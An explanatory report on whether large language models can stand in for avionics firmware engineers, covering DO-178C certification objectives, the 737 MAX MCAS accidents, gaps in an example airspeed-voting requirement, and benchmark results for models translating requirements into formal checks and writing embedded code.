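# Can large language models stand in for expert engineers in avionics firmware and other safety-critical software?

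## What avionics firmware has to satisfy and what its experts do

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including its instruments, autopilot, navigation equipment, and the computers that control the engines and move the control surfaces. Firmware is the software that manufacturers store permanently in this equipment, where it runs on a small dedicated processor and starts automatically when the power comes on. An error in it can kill people, so an aviation authority has to accept evidence about the software before an airliner carrying it can enter service. Large language models, neural networks trained on text and code that write both in response to instructions, now produce a great deal of ordinary software. Whether one could stand in for an avionics engineer depends on everything the engineer has to deliver, which includes more than code.

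In an invented example, an aircraft has three airspeed sources, and its firmware reads all three 50 times a second and outputs the middle value. It also flags any source that differs from the middle value by more than 10 knots for 50 consecutive cycles, or one second. If the sources read 142, 140 and 95 knots, the firmware outputs 140, and it flags the third source if that source stays low for a second. A competent student could write this in an afternoon, in perhaps thirty lines of C.

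The thirty lines are harder to write when they have to run in an aircraft. A new cycle begins every 20 milliseconds, and the software has to read, compare and output within that time on every cycle, alongside any other software on the processor. Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest the code can ever take on its processor, rather than the average. Rapita Systems' *What is Aerospace Software Testing?* lists worst-case timing analysis next to functional testing as a standard part of the work. Memory is also small and fixed. If the stack, which holds the working data of unfinished function calls, overflows into other data, even a correct algorithm produces wrong results. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* lists stack usage, worst-case timing and the absence of runtime errors, such as division by zero, among the things to verify at code level.

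Airspeed code also has to handle sensor faults. A probe can ice over, a wire can work loose, and a converter can keep delivering its last good number long after it has stopped measuring. The code still has to output something 20 milliseconds later, and the flight can't be paused while a unit reboots. Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts malfunction and unintended function as failures along with loss of function. A plausible but wrong airspeed is worse than a software crash that blanks the display, because it gives pilots no reason to check another instrument.

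### Failure categories and the one-in-a-billion figure

The evidence that software needs depends on what its failure could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises five categories of failure condition on large aeroplanes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. It added the hazardous category to its rules only with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which brought them into line with European practice. More severe failure conditions must be rarer. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a major failure condition may occur on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

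People often attach that last figure to the wrong thing. It is a limit on each catastrophic failure condition taken separately, and an aircraft may have many of them. One might be "all airspeed displays show the same wrong value without a warning". The FAA traces the number to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which left a budget of one per ten million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions, and divided:

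10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

None of these inputs was precise. The FAA keeps the result because safety in service has been acceptable, and it warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals.

Besides meeting the numerical requirement, a system must have no single failure that can lead to a catastrophic condition. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. Three airspeed sources do not protect against a mistake in the one program that compares them, because that mistake affects all three readings at once.

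Failure-rate calculations also work poorly for software. A pump wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a program doesn't wear out; it fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake already in the code. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, which is why aviation relies on a disciplined process for finding and removing them. Test hours can prove only a limited amount about rare failures, and testing every case is impractical even for the airspeed code. If each reading is a 16-bit number, a single cycle has 2⁴⁸ possible inputs, about 281 trillion. A test rig running a million of them a second would need almost nine years to try them all, and the flag depends on 50 cycles in a row.

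### Software levels, objectives and independence

The disciplined process is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, the latest in a series that began in 1982. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, of complying with the rules. Under EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software level. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for example that the requirements are accurate and consistent. The company chooses its own methods for meeting each objective.

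Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author has to check it. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a summary by a maker of testing tools, the purpose is to keep one misinterpretation from entering both the design and the check on it, which engineers call a common-cause error. DO-178C does not require the checker to have a separate employer or reporting line, so a colleague on the same team qualifies. At the levels where independence is required, the person who wrote the source code may not write the tests against its detailed requirements but may write tests against the broader ones. A tool can also provide the independence if it has been through tool qualification, the procedure that allows engineers to rely on a tool's output without checking it.

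The software level, from A to E, follows from the worst effect that a failure of the software could have. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* gives these counts:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
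| C | Major: significant loss of margin or extra crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or extra workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published figures for the last column disagree. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, three more at every level than the Ansys count. The best check is *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by two NASA researchers for the FAA that reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C. It finds two objectives for quality assurance at Level D, where no other activity requires independence, and this fits the Ansys count. It also finds three objectives for dealing with the certification authority that stay the same from Level D to Level A. Rapita may have counted those three as well, but that is a guess.

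The same Rapita table lists a failure rate for each level, including one in a billion for Level A. These rates are targets for failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, so a company that satisfies all 71 objectives has not shown that its code fails less than once in a billion hours.

Most of the objectives first apply at Level C, which adds 36 to Level D's 26. Level A adds only two to Level B's, but the number that require independence rises by twelve. Holloway and Graydon conclude that every difference between the objectives for A and B is a matter of confidence. The airspeed code could therefore be the same thirty lines at either level, and a model that writes them well has done the part of the job that changes least between levels. At Level A, other people would have to check more of the code, and the tests would have to meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage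 (MC/DC), in which each condition is shown to affect its decision by itself.

Engineers choose the level earlier, in the safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems; DO-178C contains no method for choosing it. A wrong choice affects all the work that follows. If they assign Level D to software whose failure would be dangerous, the team will work to only 26 objectives and is more likely to miss a critical error. The level of the airspeed code would depend on what else the aircraft's pilots can consult and whether an autopilot acts on the output.

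### From a system need to a certificate

Before considering code, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each aircraft function were lost or went wrong. The FAA states that this assessment "requires experienced engineering judgment", because the danger lies in the failure condition that nobody listed. It also wants several disciplines involved, since failures that look minor individually can be catastrophic together. Engineers then derive the system requirements from the assessment and allocate some of them to software.

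In the airspeed example, someone has to anticipate two probes icing up together. If they read 90 and 92 knots while the healthy probe reads 140, the middle value is 92, and a second later the software flags the only correct source. The software has met its requirement, so comparing the code with the requirement will not reveal a fault.

Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification shows that each work product, such as the code, meets its requirements. Validation shows that the requirements are right and complete. The airspeed code passes verification, but the problem with the iced probes is a failure of validation. DO-178C is largely about verification. Holloway and Graydon point out that it takes the system requirements as given, so a team that follows it may correctly implement bad requirements.

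The software team next writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do as seen from outside. The sentences about the middle value and the 10-knot flag are examples. The expert's skill here is mostly in noticing what is missing, such as what should happen if a source sends no reading, whether a flagged source still counts towards the middle value, and whether its flag can ever be cleared.

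One drone project shows how engineers find such gaps. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, followed the Level B objectives for software that steers a drone away from other traffic. They wrote their requirements in Alloy, a formal language with an analyser that searches for situations that break a stated rule. They found wrong assumptions about detection range and unclear priorities between threats in the system requirements. The high-level requirements looked consistent until a failed check showed that the software could identify a collision threat and order no manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority. The team rewrote both, added two more, and repeated the check without finding a counterexample. A reviewer who had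 not drafted the requirements then reviewed them using a checklist.

The analyser found the gap only after a person thought to ask about unanswered threats, and it could not determine how the drone should respond to them. The team did not complete the integration phase, so their results cover requirements, design and code but not a finished system.

Designers next write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. For the airspeed flag, the requirements are to keep one counter per source, add one in each cycle where the difference exceeds 10 knots, reset the counter to zero in any other cycle, and raise the flag when the counter reaches 50. This is a faithful reading of "50 cycles running", but it never flags a source with a loose connector that reads correctly for just one cycle every half-second. An engineer who has dealt with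 loose connectors will ask whether that is acceptable. Designers also have to add requirements, such as treating a missing reading as a disagreement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the team has to send them back to the people doing the safety assessment, so someone must recognise that an apparent programming detail affects the aircraft.

Programmers then write the source code to a coding standard. DO-178C does not name one, but the most popular choice is the MISRA rules, which exclude C and C++ constructs known to be ambiguous or unsafe. Every piece of code has to trace up to a low-level requirement, then to a high-level one and on to the system requirements, and every requirement has to trace down to code. Tracing reveals functions that nobody asked for and requirements that nobody implemented, but it does not show that the pieces work together. Mobility Engineering Technology's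 *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* gives the example of one routine that calculates airspeed and another that displays it. If the display routine runs first, it shows an old value, even though each routine is correct when tested alone. Programmers need judgement to get order and timing right, and to anticipate how the compiler and processor will treat the code.

Verification runs alongside all of this. Rapita Systems divides it into review, testing, and analysis, which is used where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive. The rules set 71 objectives but still leave a lot to opinion. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C requires requirements to be accurate but never defines what that means. A reviewer who marks a requirement as accurate is relying on training and past projects, and another reviewer may disagree. For many objectives, Holloway and Graydon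 could find no stated reason why meeting them is sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but could not agree why.

Certification is the last step, but discussions with the authority begin early. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the authority first consults the manufacturer to establish which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will comply. For software, the company submits a plan and, at the end, a summary of what it did. EASA can require any other data it needs to confirm that the objectives have been met. Approval covers a specific product, which Holloway and Graydon think is wise because whether the evidence suffices depends on details that exist only in a real project. At this stage, the expert has to know which evidence will withstand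 questioning and answer the authority's questions about it.

### What it would mean for a model to do this work

A large language model writes code by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the request and what it has written so far. It is first trained to predict text and code, then trained further with rewards for following instructions and writing programs that work. It has no access to the probe's data sheet or the target processor unless somebody supplies them. A coding agent puts the model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, compile the code or run the tests. A surrounding program carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model revises its work until the tests pass or it reaches a set limit. This loop is good at removing errors that a tool can report. In the airspeed example, a compiler will report a missing bracket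 and a test will report a counter that stops at 49, but no tool will report the problem with iced probes unless someone has written a test for it.

"Can a model replace the expert?" can mean three things. In the most literal sense, the model works alone. Given the need for a reliable airspeed, it has to deliver the requirements, code, tests and evidence without an engineer correcting it along the way, and it is compared with a qualified engineer who has no model. This arrangement makes independence difficult, because DO-178C assumes that a second party does the checking, and two runs of the same model may share the same misreading.

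A non-expert in charge of the model is a second party of a sort. They can describe what is wanted, run the agent and see whether the tests pass, but they cannot tell whether a plausible requirement is sound. Much therefore depends on how visible the model's mistakes are. Anyone can see that a build has failed, but a flag that marks the only healthy airspeed source as faulty looks on screen like a working feature.

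The remaining comparison is between an expert who uses a model and an expert who doesn't. A good result gives employers a reason to buy the tool, but it is weak evidence that the model could replace anyone, because the result depends partly on the expert's judgement. For example, an engineer who rejects two of a model's five drafts and corrects the timing in a third may well finish sooner than a colleague working by hand, but a non-expert might have kept the two rejected drafts.

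## Writing the requirements

As the iced probes showed, code can pass verification and still be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX is a real example. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a false sensor reading set off a software function called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### What Boeing required of MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. As the MAX approaches a stall, its engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. The FAA (2022), in its summary of the aircraft's return to service, says the choice of remedy was Boeing's, and Boeing chose software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation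 System (MCAS) tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to restore the required feel. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack is high.

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and it took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

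On Lion Air Flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. A test that fed the code a high angle and expected a nose-down command would have passed on both aircraft.

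The mistakes were in the assumptions behind the requirements, especially those about pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two categories below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, hold the nose up with the column, remove the remaining force with the trim switches and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. It expected a response within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column in under two seconds but took about ten seconds to use the trim switches. On the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, the crew cut off the electric trim only after three minutes and 40 seconds and twelve activations.

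KNKT notes that Boeing could have used both sensors, but the "major" rating did not require it to. A rough calculation in the same report shows that the rating also determined whether the sensors' failure rate was acceptable. About 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown some 2,000 hours each, for a total of a million sensor-hours, and one sensor had failed. That rate is well within the limit for a major condition, one in 100,000 hours, but ten times too high for a hazardous one. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, but even a better estimate would have been compared with the wrong limit.

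Boeing tested the hazard on pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop and the column grow heavy. On the accident flights, the false angle of attack also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The two investigations differ on whether the simulator pilots faced the full stabiliser movement. KNKT says the trials covered MCAS's original limit of 0.6 degrees but never the later limit of 2.5. The NTSB reports that Boeing repeated the pilot evaluation after expanding MCAS and kept the rating.

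People inside Boeing had noticed the weak points. The *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's inquiry describes a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the outcome catastrophic. From 2015, Boeing recorded this in its requirements document for MCAS, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which was longer than the assumed three. In 2016, after another test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf questioned those activations. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded in its review that there was "No real requirement violation".

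Business Jet Traveler, summarising the committee's findings, reports that MCAS broke Boeing's internal design guidelines, including one that ruled out "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". But a tester cannot check for such interaction until somebody who understands flying has decided which behaviour counts as objectionable.

The MAX also had a more ordinary defect, in which the software did not match the design. The certified design included an alert on every MAX for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but a subcontractor's software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Comparing the software with the design exposes this kind of error, although Boeing and the FAA both missed it until the aircraft was in service. The same comparison would not have revealed a fault in MCAS's reliance on one sensor,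 because that was part of the design.

### Finding out what the aircraft needs

Engineers begin with elicitation, finding out from people and records what a system has to do and what could go wrong. A model can help by reading accident reports and fault logs, drafting questions for pilots and mechanics, and turning the answers into numbered requirements. KNKT counts 25 false or unexpected stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in the 737 fleet over 17 years, most of them from angle-of-attack faults, and concludes that Boeing should have foreseen such a failure. A model given those records could probably have found the pattern.

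A language model would have been less likely than Boeing's engineers to doubt the guidance. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, industry standards assumed that pilots would reliably respond to a failure within three seconds. A model trained on those standards might well have produced the same hazard assessment, with proper references, and a non-expert would have had no grounds for rejecting it. Newer models can draw on the accident reports, which helps with angle-of-attack sensors but not with a false assumption that nobody has yet exposed. Boeing's experts made this mistake without a model, but some of them came close to catching it, once because a simulated flight had gone badly.

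Much of the knowledge needed to write requirements concerns how one system affects another. On the 737 MAX, a single bad sensor moved the stabiliser, shook the control column and distorted the displayed airspeed and altitude. JATR (2019), an international review of the MAX's certification, warns that effects on the whole aircraft become harder to address as its systems grow more complex. A model would need the wiring, data flows, cockpit alerts and crew procedures of the particular aircraft to anticipate these effects. Manufacturers do not publish most of this, so somebody has to know what to give the model.

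Engineers then refine the results into high-level and low-level requirements, and changing one number can invalidate the safety assessment. Boeing raised the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the function needed more movement at low speed. The stabiliser had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, which two uncorrected activations could use up under the new limit, compared with seven under the old one. Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment but did not update every document that depended on the figure, and KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

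A model with access to all the documents could list every passage that relies on 0.6 degrees. This task suits a model because it is long and dull, and an engineer can check the results one by one. Models can also expand a high-level requirement into low-level ones, such as the counters and thresholds behind the airspeed flag. But each choice they add is a derived requirement, so it has to go back to the safety assessors. Deciding whether 2.5 degrees makes a major condition catastrophic takes aerodynamic data and input from pilots.

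### Making a requirement precise

A checking tool needs a specification, which is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to compare with code. One form is the assertion, a statement in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches it. For the airspeed code, an assertion might be that the output equals the middle of the three readings. Many aerospace engineers do not know the formal logics that such tools use, so translating requirements from English tends to be slow and to depend on specialists.

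In July 2025, Wang, Farrell and colleagues tested whether models could translate English requirements into formal assertions (*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*). They used nine small aerospace components from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, including a monitor for triplicated signals and an airspeed monitor, together with their 58 requirements in ordinary English. Each component had between 41 and 251 lines of C code, which a tool had generated from diagrams. For each requirement, a model received the English text and the code, wrote a half-formal version that a person could read, and turned that into assertions. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, then checked whether any behaviour of the code within a set number of steps broke an assertion. For comparison, the researchers used CoCoSim, part of a NASA toolchain for which people had translated the same requirements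 by hand.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's assertions were logically equivalent to the hand-written ones for 46 of the 58 requirements, or 79%. The people using CoCoSim could express only 54 of the 58, so the rate was 85% for the requirements that had a hand-written assertion. ChatGPT did much worse, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, failed at every task and was dropped from the study.

| Out of 58 requirements | Claude with ESBMC | ChatGPT with ESBMC | CoCoSim |
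|---|---|---|---|
| Turned into usable checks | 58 | 35 | 54 |
| Checks completed | 27 | 15 | 27 |
| False positives | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The 46.5% "verification accuracy" that the abstract reports for Claude is the share of checks that Claude with ESBMC completed, 27 of 58. Most of the others ran out of time in ESBMC. Thirteen of the 27 came from a single component that served as training material for all the tools. On the other 45 requirements, Claude with ESBMC completed 14 checks, or 31%, the same number as CoCoSim.

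The combination found two errors that CoCoSim and a second conventional tool had missed. One concerned the very operation that the airspeed code performs. The component found the middle of three values by averaging them and choosing the value nearest the average, which always works with exact numbers. Computers round, however. Given roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and a number close to zero, the code lost both small values when it added them to the huge one. They then appeared equally far from the average, and it returned the one close to zero instead of 2.0. CoCoSim had calculated with exact fractions and so could not see the problem. A direct comparison avoids it:

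middle = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)).

No working probe reports 10²⁴ knots, but a corrupted data word might contain that value. ESBMC deserves most of the credit for finding the error because it reproduces the computer's rounding. Claude wrote an assertion accurate enough for the error to violate. Claude's automatic translation also avoided a mistake in the earlier human work, where someone had connected a constant zero instead of a "+1", so the check ignored inputs above 50.

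Claude's own failures bear more directly on whether a model could replace the expert. The document for the signal monitor described a "miscompare" as a difference between signals, but the code took a vote among three signals and marked the odd one out as faulty. Claude translated the poor description as written, and no step in the process caught the mismatch. For the airspeed monitor, Claude did not add the human team's assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero. A few cases in which the task was to translate are too little evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot improve or extend a requirement. Leaving the assumption out may even have been the better choice, since an unwritten assumption narrows what a check covers without anyone being told.

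Showing the model the code also has a drawback. To express "no failure" in one requirement, Claude used the code's own internal status variable. If the code sets that variable wrongly, the assertion relies on the same wrong value, which creates a common-cause error in what should be an independent check.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the 79% probably understates what current ones can do. Clearer input should help too. *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software* (Zrelli, 2025) proposes a controlled language (a restricted form of English whose rules exclude ambiguous wording) and a data set for training models to translate requirements into temporal logic. Zrelli grades a translation by whether it is identical or equivalent to a reference formula. This measures how faithfully the formula represents the written requirement, so a wrong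 requirement can still be translated faithfully and lead to a correct proof.

### Gaps in the airspeed requirement

A requirement can be precise and still omit a case. The airspeed firmware outputs the middle of three readings, but its text does not cover what happens when there are only two. Suppose source 1 reads 142 knots, source 2 reads 120, and source 3 has stopped sending after a last reading of 141. The programmer has to do something, and at least three options look reasonable:

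| Treatment of source 3 | Output | Sources flagged after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Count the missing reading as zero | 120 knots | 1 and 3 |
| Keep using its last reading | 141 knots | 2 |
| Average the other two sources | 131 knots | 1 and 2 |

A model asked only to implement the text is likely to pick one of these, perhaps with a comment in the code. All three versions compile and pass tests that use three valid readings. A non-expert would not learn that the model had made a safety decision.

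The right decision depends on the aircraft and on who uses the speed reading. Displaying too high a speed is dangerous near a stall, and displaying too low a speed is dangerous near the aircraft's maximum speed. The best output might be no speed, with a warning and a signal that disconnects the autopilot.

The two iced probes, which read 90 and 92 knots and outvote the sound one at 140, are a harder problem. A model might add a sensible-looking rule that flagged sources no longer count. Suppose the first probe then thaws, so the readings are 140, 92 and 140. Under the original text, the output is correct again at once. Under the added rule, the sound probe stays excluded, leaving the firmware with only 140 and 92.

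No rule for combining the three readings can solve this, because two probes that ice over together look the same as one probe that reads too high. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as the current drawn by the probe heaters, satellite navigation, or a limit on how fast an airliner can lose speed. None of these is enough alone. For example, the speed-loss check would miss ice that builds up slowly. Somebody has to know which signals reach this computer and whether two of the heaters share a power supply.

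Whoever writes the requirements also has to consider what the pilots will see. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators, whose findings the NTSB cites, concluded that the sequence of failure messages had not helped the crew to diagnose the blockage quickly or connect it with the right procedure. A firmware team could therefore get the voting between sensors right and still leave the crew with messages they cannot interpret.

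A different prompt may reveal more of these gaps. An engineer can ask the model, before it writes any code, to list every situation in which the text doesn't determine the output, every fault that could make the output wrong without raising a flag, and the facts needed to settle these cases. A current model's list would very likely include the missing third reading and ice on several probes, since published accident reports discuss blocked probes in detail. Without a wiring diagram, the list would be less likely to include the shared heater supply. The model could also turn its list into properties for an analyser like the one that found the unanswered collision threat in the drone project.

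The list still needs somebody who can judge the answers. In December 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. Six months later another asked what would happen if the angle of attack was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, according to the House Transportation Committee. The employee had asked the right question but received a false answer. A non-expert who asks a model the same question has to be able to recognise a confident wrong answer, or know which test would reveal it.

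### Trying the requirements out on pilots

Boeing's correction of MCAS consisted largely of new requirements. According to the FAA, MCAS must now disregard an angle-of-attack reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees, activate no more than once for each high-angle event, and stop before the stabiliser moves so far that pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column alone. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. The difficulty had been in recognising that the aircraft needed these requirements, since none of them looks especially hard to program.

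Validation then required evidence from outside the code. Boeing and the FAA tested the response to a falsely high angle-of-attack reading and the aircraft's behaviour in a stall with MCAS on and off. The two-person crews who flew an engineering simulator included airline pilots chosen to represent a range of experience, licences and crew positions. This addressed a weakness in the original certification, in which test pilots had demonstrated compliance. KNKT observes that test pilots normally have exceptional skill, even though they are trained to imitate an average crew. The FAA concluded that no failure of the revised system would depend on exceptional piloting or an immediate reaction. In September 2020, authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union completed a further evaluation of the changes and the new training.

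A model could help plan such trials by generating combinations of faults that a busy engineer might overlook, and it could analyse the recordings afterwards. It could also predict how long a first officer would take to reach the right switch with three alarms sounding. But it would base that prediction on published guidance and past accidents, and the three seconds also came from published guidance. For the airspeed firmware, somebody would have to put ordinary crews in a simulator, ice up two probes and see whether they believe the 92 knots on the display. If the crews believe it, the requirement has to change.

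## Generating the code

Once the team has settled the airspeed requirements, including what to do when a source stops sending data, someone has to turn them into code that compiles, runs on the target processor and works with the attached hardware. In 2024 Englhardt and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on low-level embedded code. Abtahi and Azim recount in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) that revision improved those results but left security gaps in the handling of memory and peripherals. The best models of late 2026 pass nearly all tests of small firmware programs if they can try their code on a simulated board.

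### Small firmware programs

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 598 tasks of the kind found in hobby electronics and household devices. A typical program reads a temperature sensor, shows the value on a small display and lights an alarm above a threshold. A coding agent wrote and compiled each program. A hidden test then ran it on an emulator, software that carries out a microcontroller's instructions. The test changed the simulated inputs at set times, checked pins, displays and messages, and failed the program if any result was wrong.

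When the agents received only compiler errors as feedback, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of the compiled programs failed the hidden test. This failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39% for the worst. Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed text raised the overall pass rate only slightly, from 79.9% to 80.8%. Letting them also change the inputs and inspect the components raised it to 89.1%, with the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 98.2%.

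Printed text can mislead because a faulty program often prints something plausible. In one task, the program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient light every second and report both. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the program printed zero for ultraviolet. A working sensor indoors would also read about zero, so nothing looked wrong. The agent found the mistake only after it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and still saw zero.

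Such experiments fixed 309 failures. A third of these involved reversed logic, such as an alarm that came on below its threshold. Another 27% were faults in the code that drives a component, such as wrong register addresses or scaling formulas. The agents still failed 501 times with full access to the simulator. In 43% of those cases the agent's simulator output already showed the fault, and in 35% the agent had tried only normal inputs.

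The test was fairly lenient. The 598 tasks have 2,749 checks in total, an average of fewer than five each, and these check outputs, not worst-case execution time or stack use. GPT-6.1 Sol also built the tasks and their hidden tests, so its own programs may contain the same misreadings. A model from another company reviewed that work, and people approved the hardware descriptions.

Zhao and colleagues also loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the emulator. The exception was a compass program that failed in the emulator but appeared to work on the board. The program skipped one of the compass chip's three readings, which, according to the data sheet, makes the chip stop updating. The board had a compatible copy of the chip that keeps updating anyway, so testing only on that board would have missed the fault that occurs with the genuine chip.

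Control-loop tasks are closer to the airspeed code. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five such tasks, again on an emulator. In the easiest, the firmware must turn a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30, turn it off above 80, and otherwise leave it as it was. It must also stop the pump if a message is malformed or the last reading is more than a second old.

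In the main trial, the agents wrote and ran their own tests, then submitted once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of its 15 runs, three on each of five tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model the researchers ran on their own graphics card, passed nine, and the smallest model passed none. GPT-5.4's one failure was on the hardest task, which no other model passed. In that task, the firmware filters, settles and drains a tank, and has to start again if the water turns cloudy partway through. Weaker models often failed simple logic tests before their code was tried on the simulated tank. GPT-5.4's 14 passes in only 15 runs are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 70% to 99%.

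A high score here is encouraging because software that handles airspeed data must also deal with stale readings and malformed messages. But the written brief told the agents how to respond to each, so the trial measured only whether a model can implement a fail-safe rule that someone else has chosen.

### Functions inside existing projects

Engineers mostly add to existing software, where a new function has to fit the project's own data and routines. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took most of its 5,142 samples from 15 open-source projects, including ArduPilot, an autopilot for drones and other vehicles. It tested six models on filling in missing functions, writing state machines (programs that move between named modes), and translating functions from one operating system to another.

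The researchers scored the generated functions and state machines from 0 to 1 for similarity to the originals, without running the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.71 on whole functions, and the other large general-purpose models scored between 0.49 and 0.54. On state machines written from requirements, the best score was 0.44.

Textual similarity to correct code is a poor measure of correctness. A function that finds the middle airspeed by sorting looks little like one that uses minimums and maximums, although both are right. Changing "greater than" to "less than" in the 10-knot check barely changes the text, but it would make the firmware flag the healthy sources.

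The scores are more useful for showing what information a model needs. Gemini's score fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when it saw none of the surrounding project. Removing only the neighbouring code lowered most models' scores by about 14 to 17%. The most common error in 50 faulty state machines, at 38%, was a mismatch with the project's own interfaces, such as calling a function that the project didn't have. In 32%, the model tested a condition at the wrong point. For example, one requirement called for a factory reset if a connection timer expired on a device's first connection, and for only a warning otherwise. The model's code entered the disconnected state before checking which case applied.

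Huang and colleagues ran the 610 translations against about three unit tests each. GLM-4.7 did best, passing 78%. The average pass rate from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread was only 0.1667, but that figure rests on a single function, which one model in six translated correctly. In a more instructive failure, a model kept the "queue empty" return value but merged "timed out" into a general error. In airspeed firmware, the same mistake could make a late reading look the same as a broken source.

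*Using Large Language Models for Aerospace Code Generation* (2025) describes an older benchmark, the one closest to flight software, which tested seven models on 825 functions from five spacecraft projects. The projects had no general set of unit tests, so its score also measures similarity. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 33.5%. A typical mistake was to invent a routine for writing to a memory address when the project already had one. The models almost never called the right routines without project code in the prompt, but supplying similar functions and their context helped considerably.

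That study limited the models to 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), or roughly a hundred lines of code. Current models can read far more, so its scores are weak evidence of how they perform. The underlying difficulty remains for avionics companies because most of their code is private and therefore absent from training data. Someone has to give the model access to that code and know which parts matter.

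| Tasks | Best model | Score | What the score measures | Where the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 small firmware programs (November 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | Programs passing every hidden check | Emulator; 60 programs repeated on real boards |
| 5 control programs (October 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 14 of 15 runs | Runs passing every hidden check | Emulator |
| 610 translations between operating systems (November 2026) | GLM-4.7 | 78.3% | Translations passing unit tests | Unit-test software, without target hardware |
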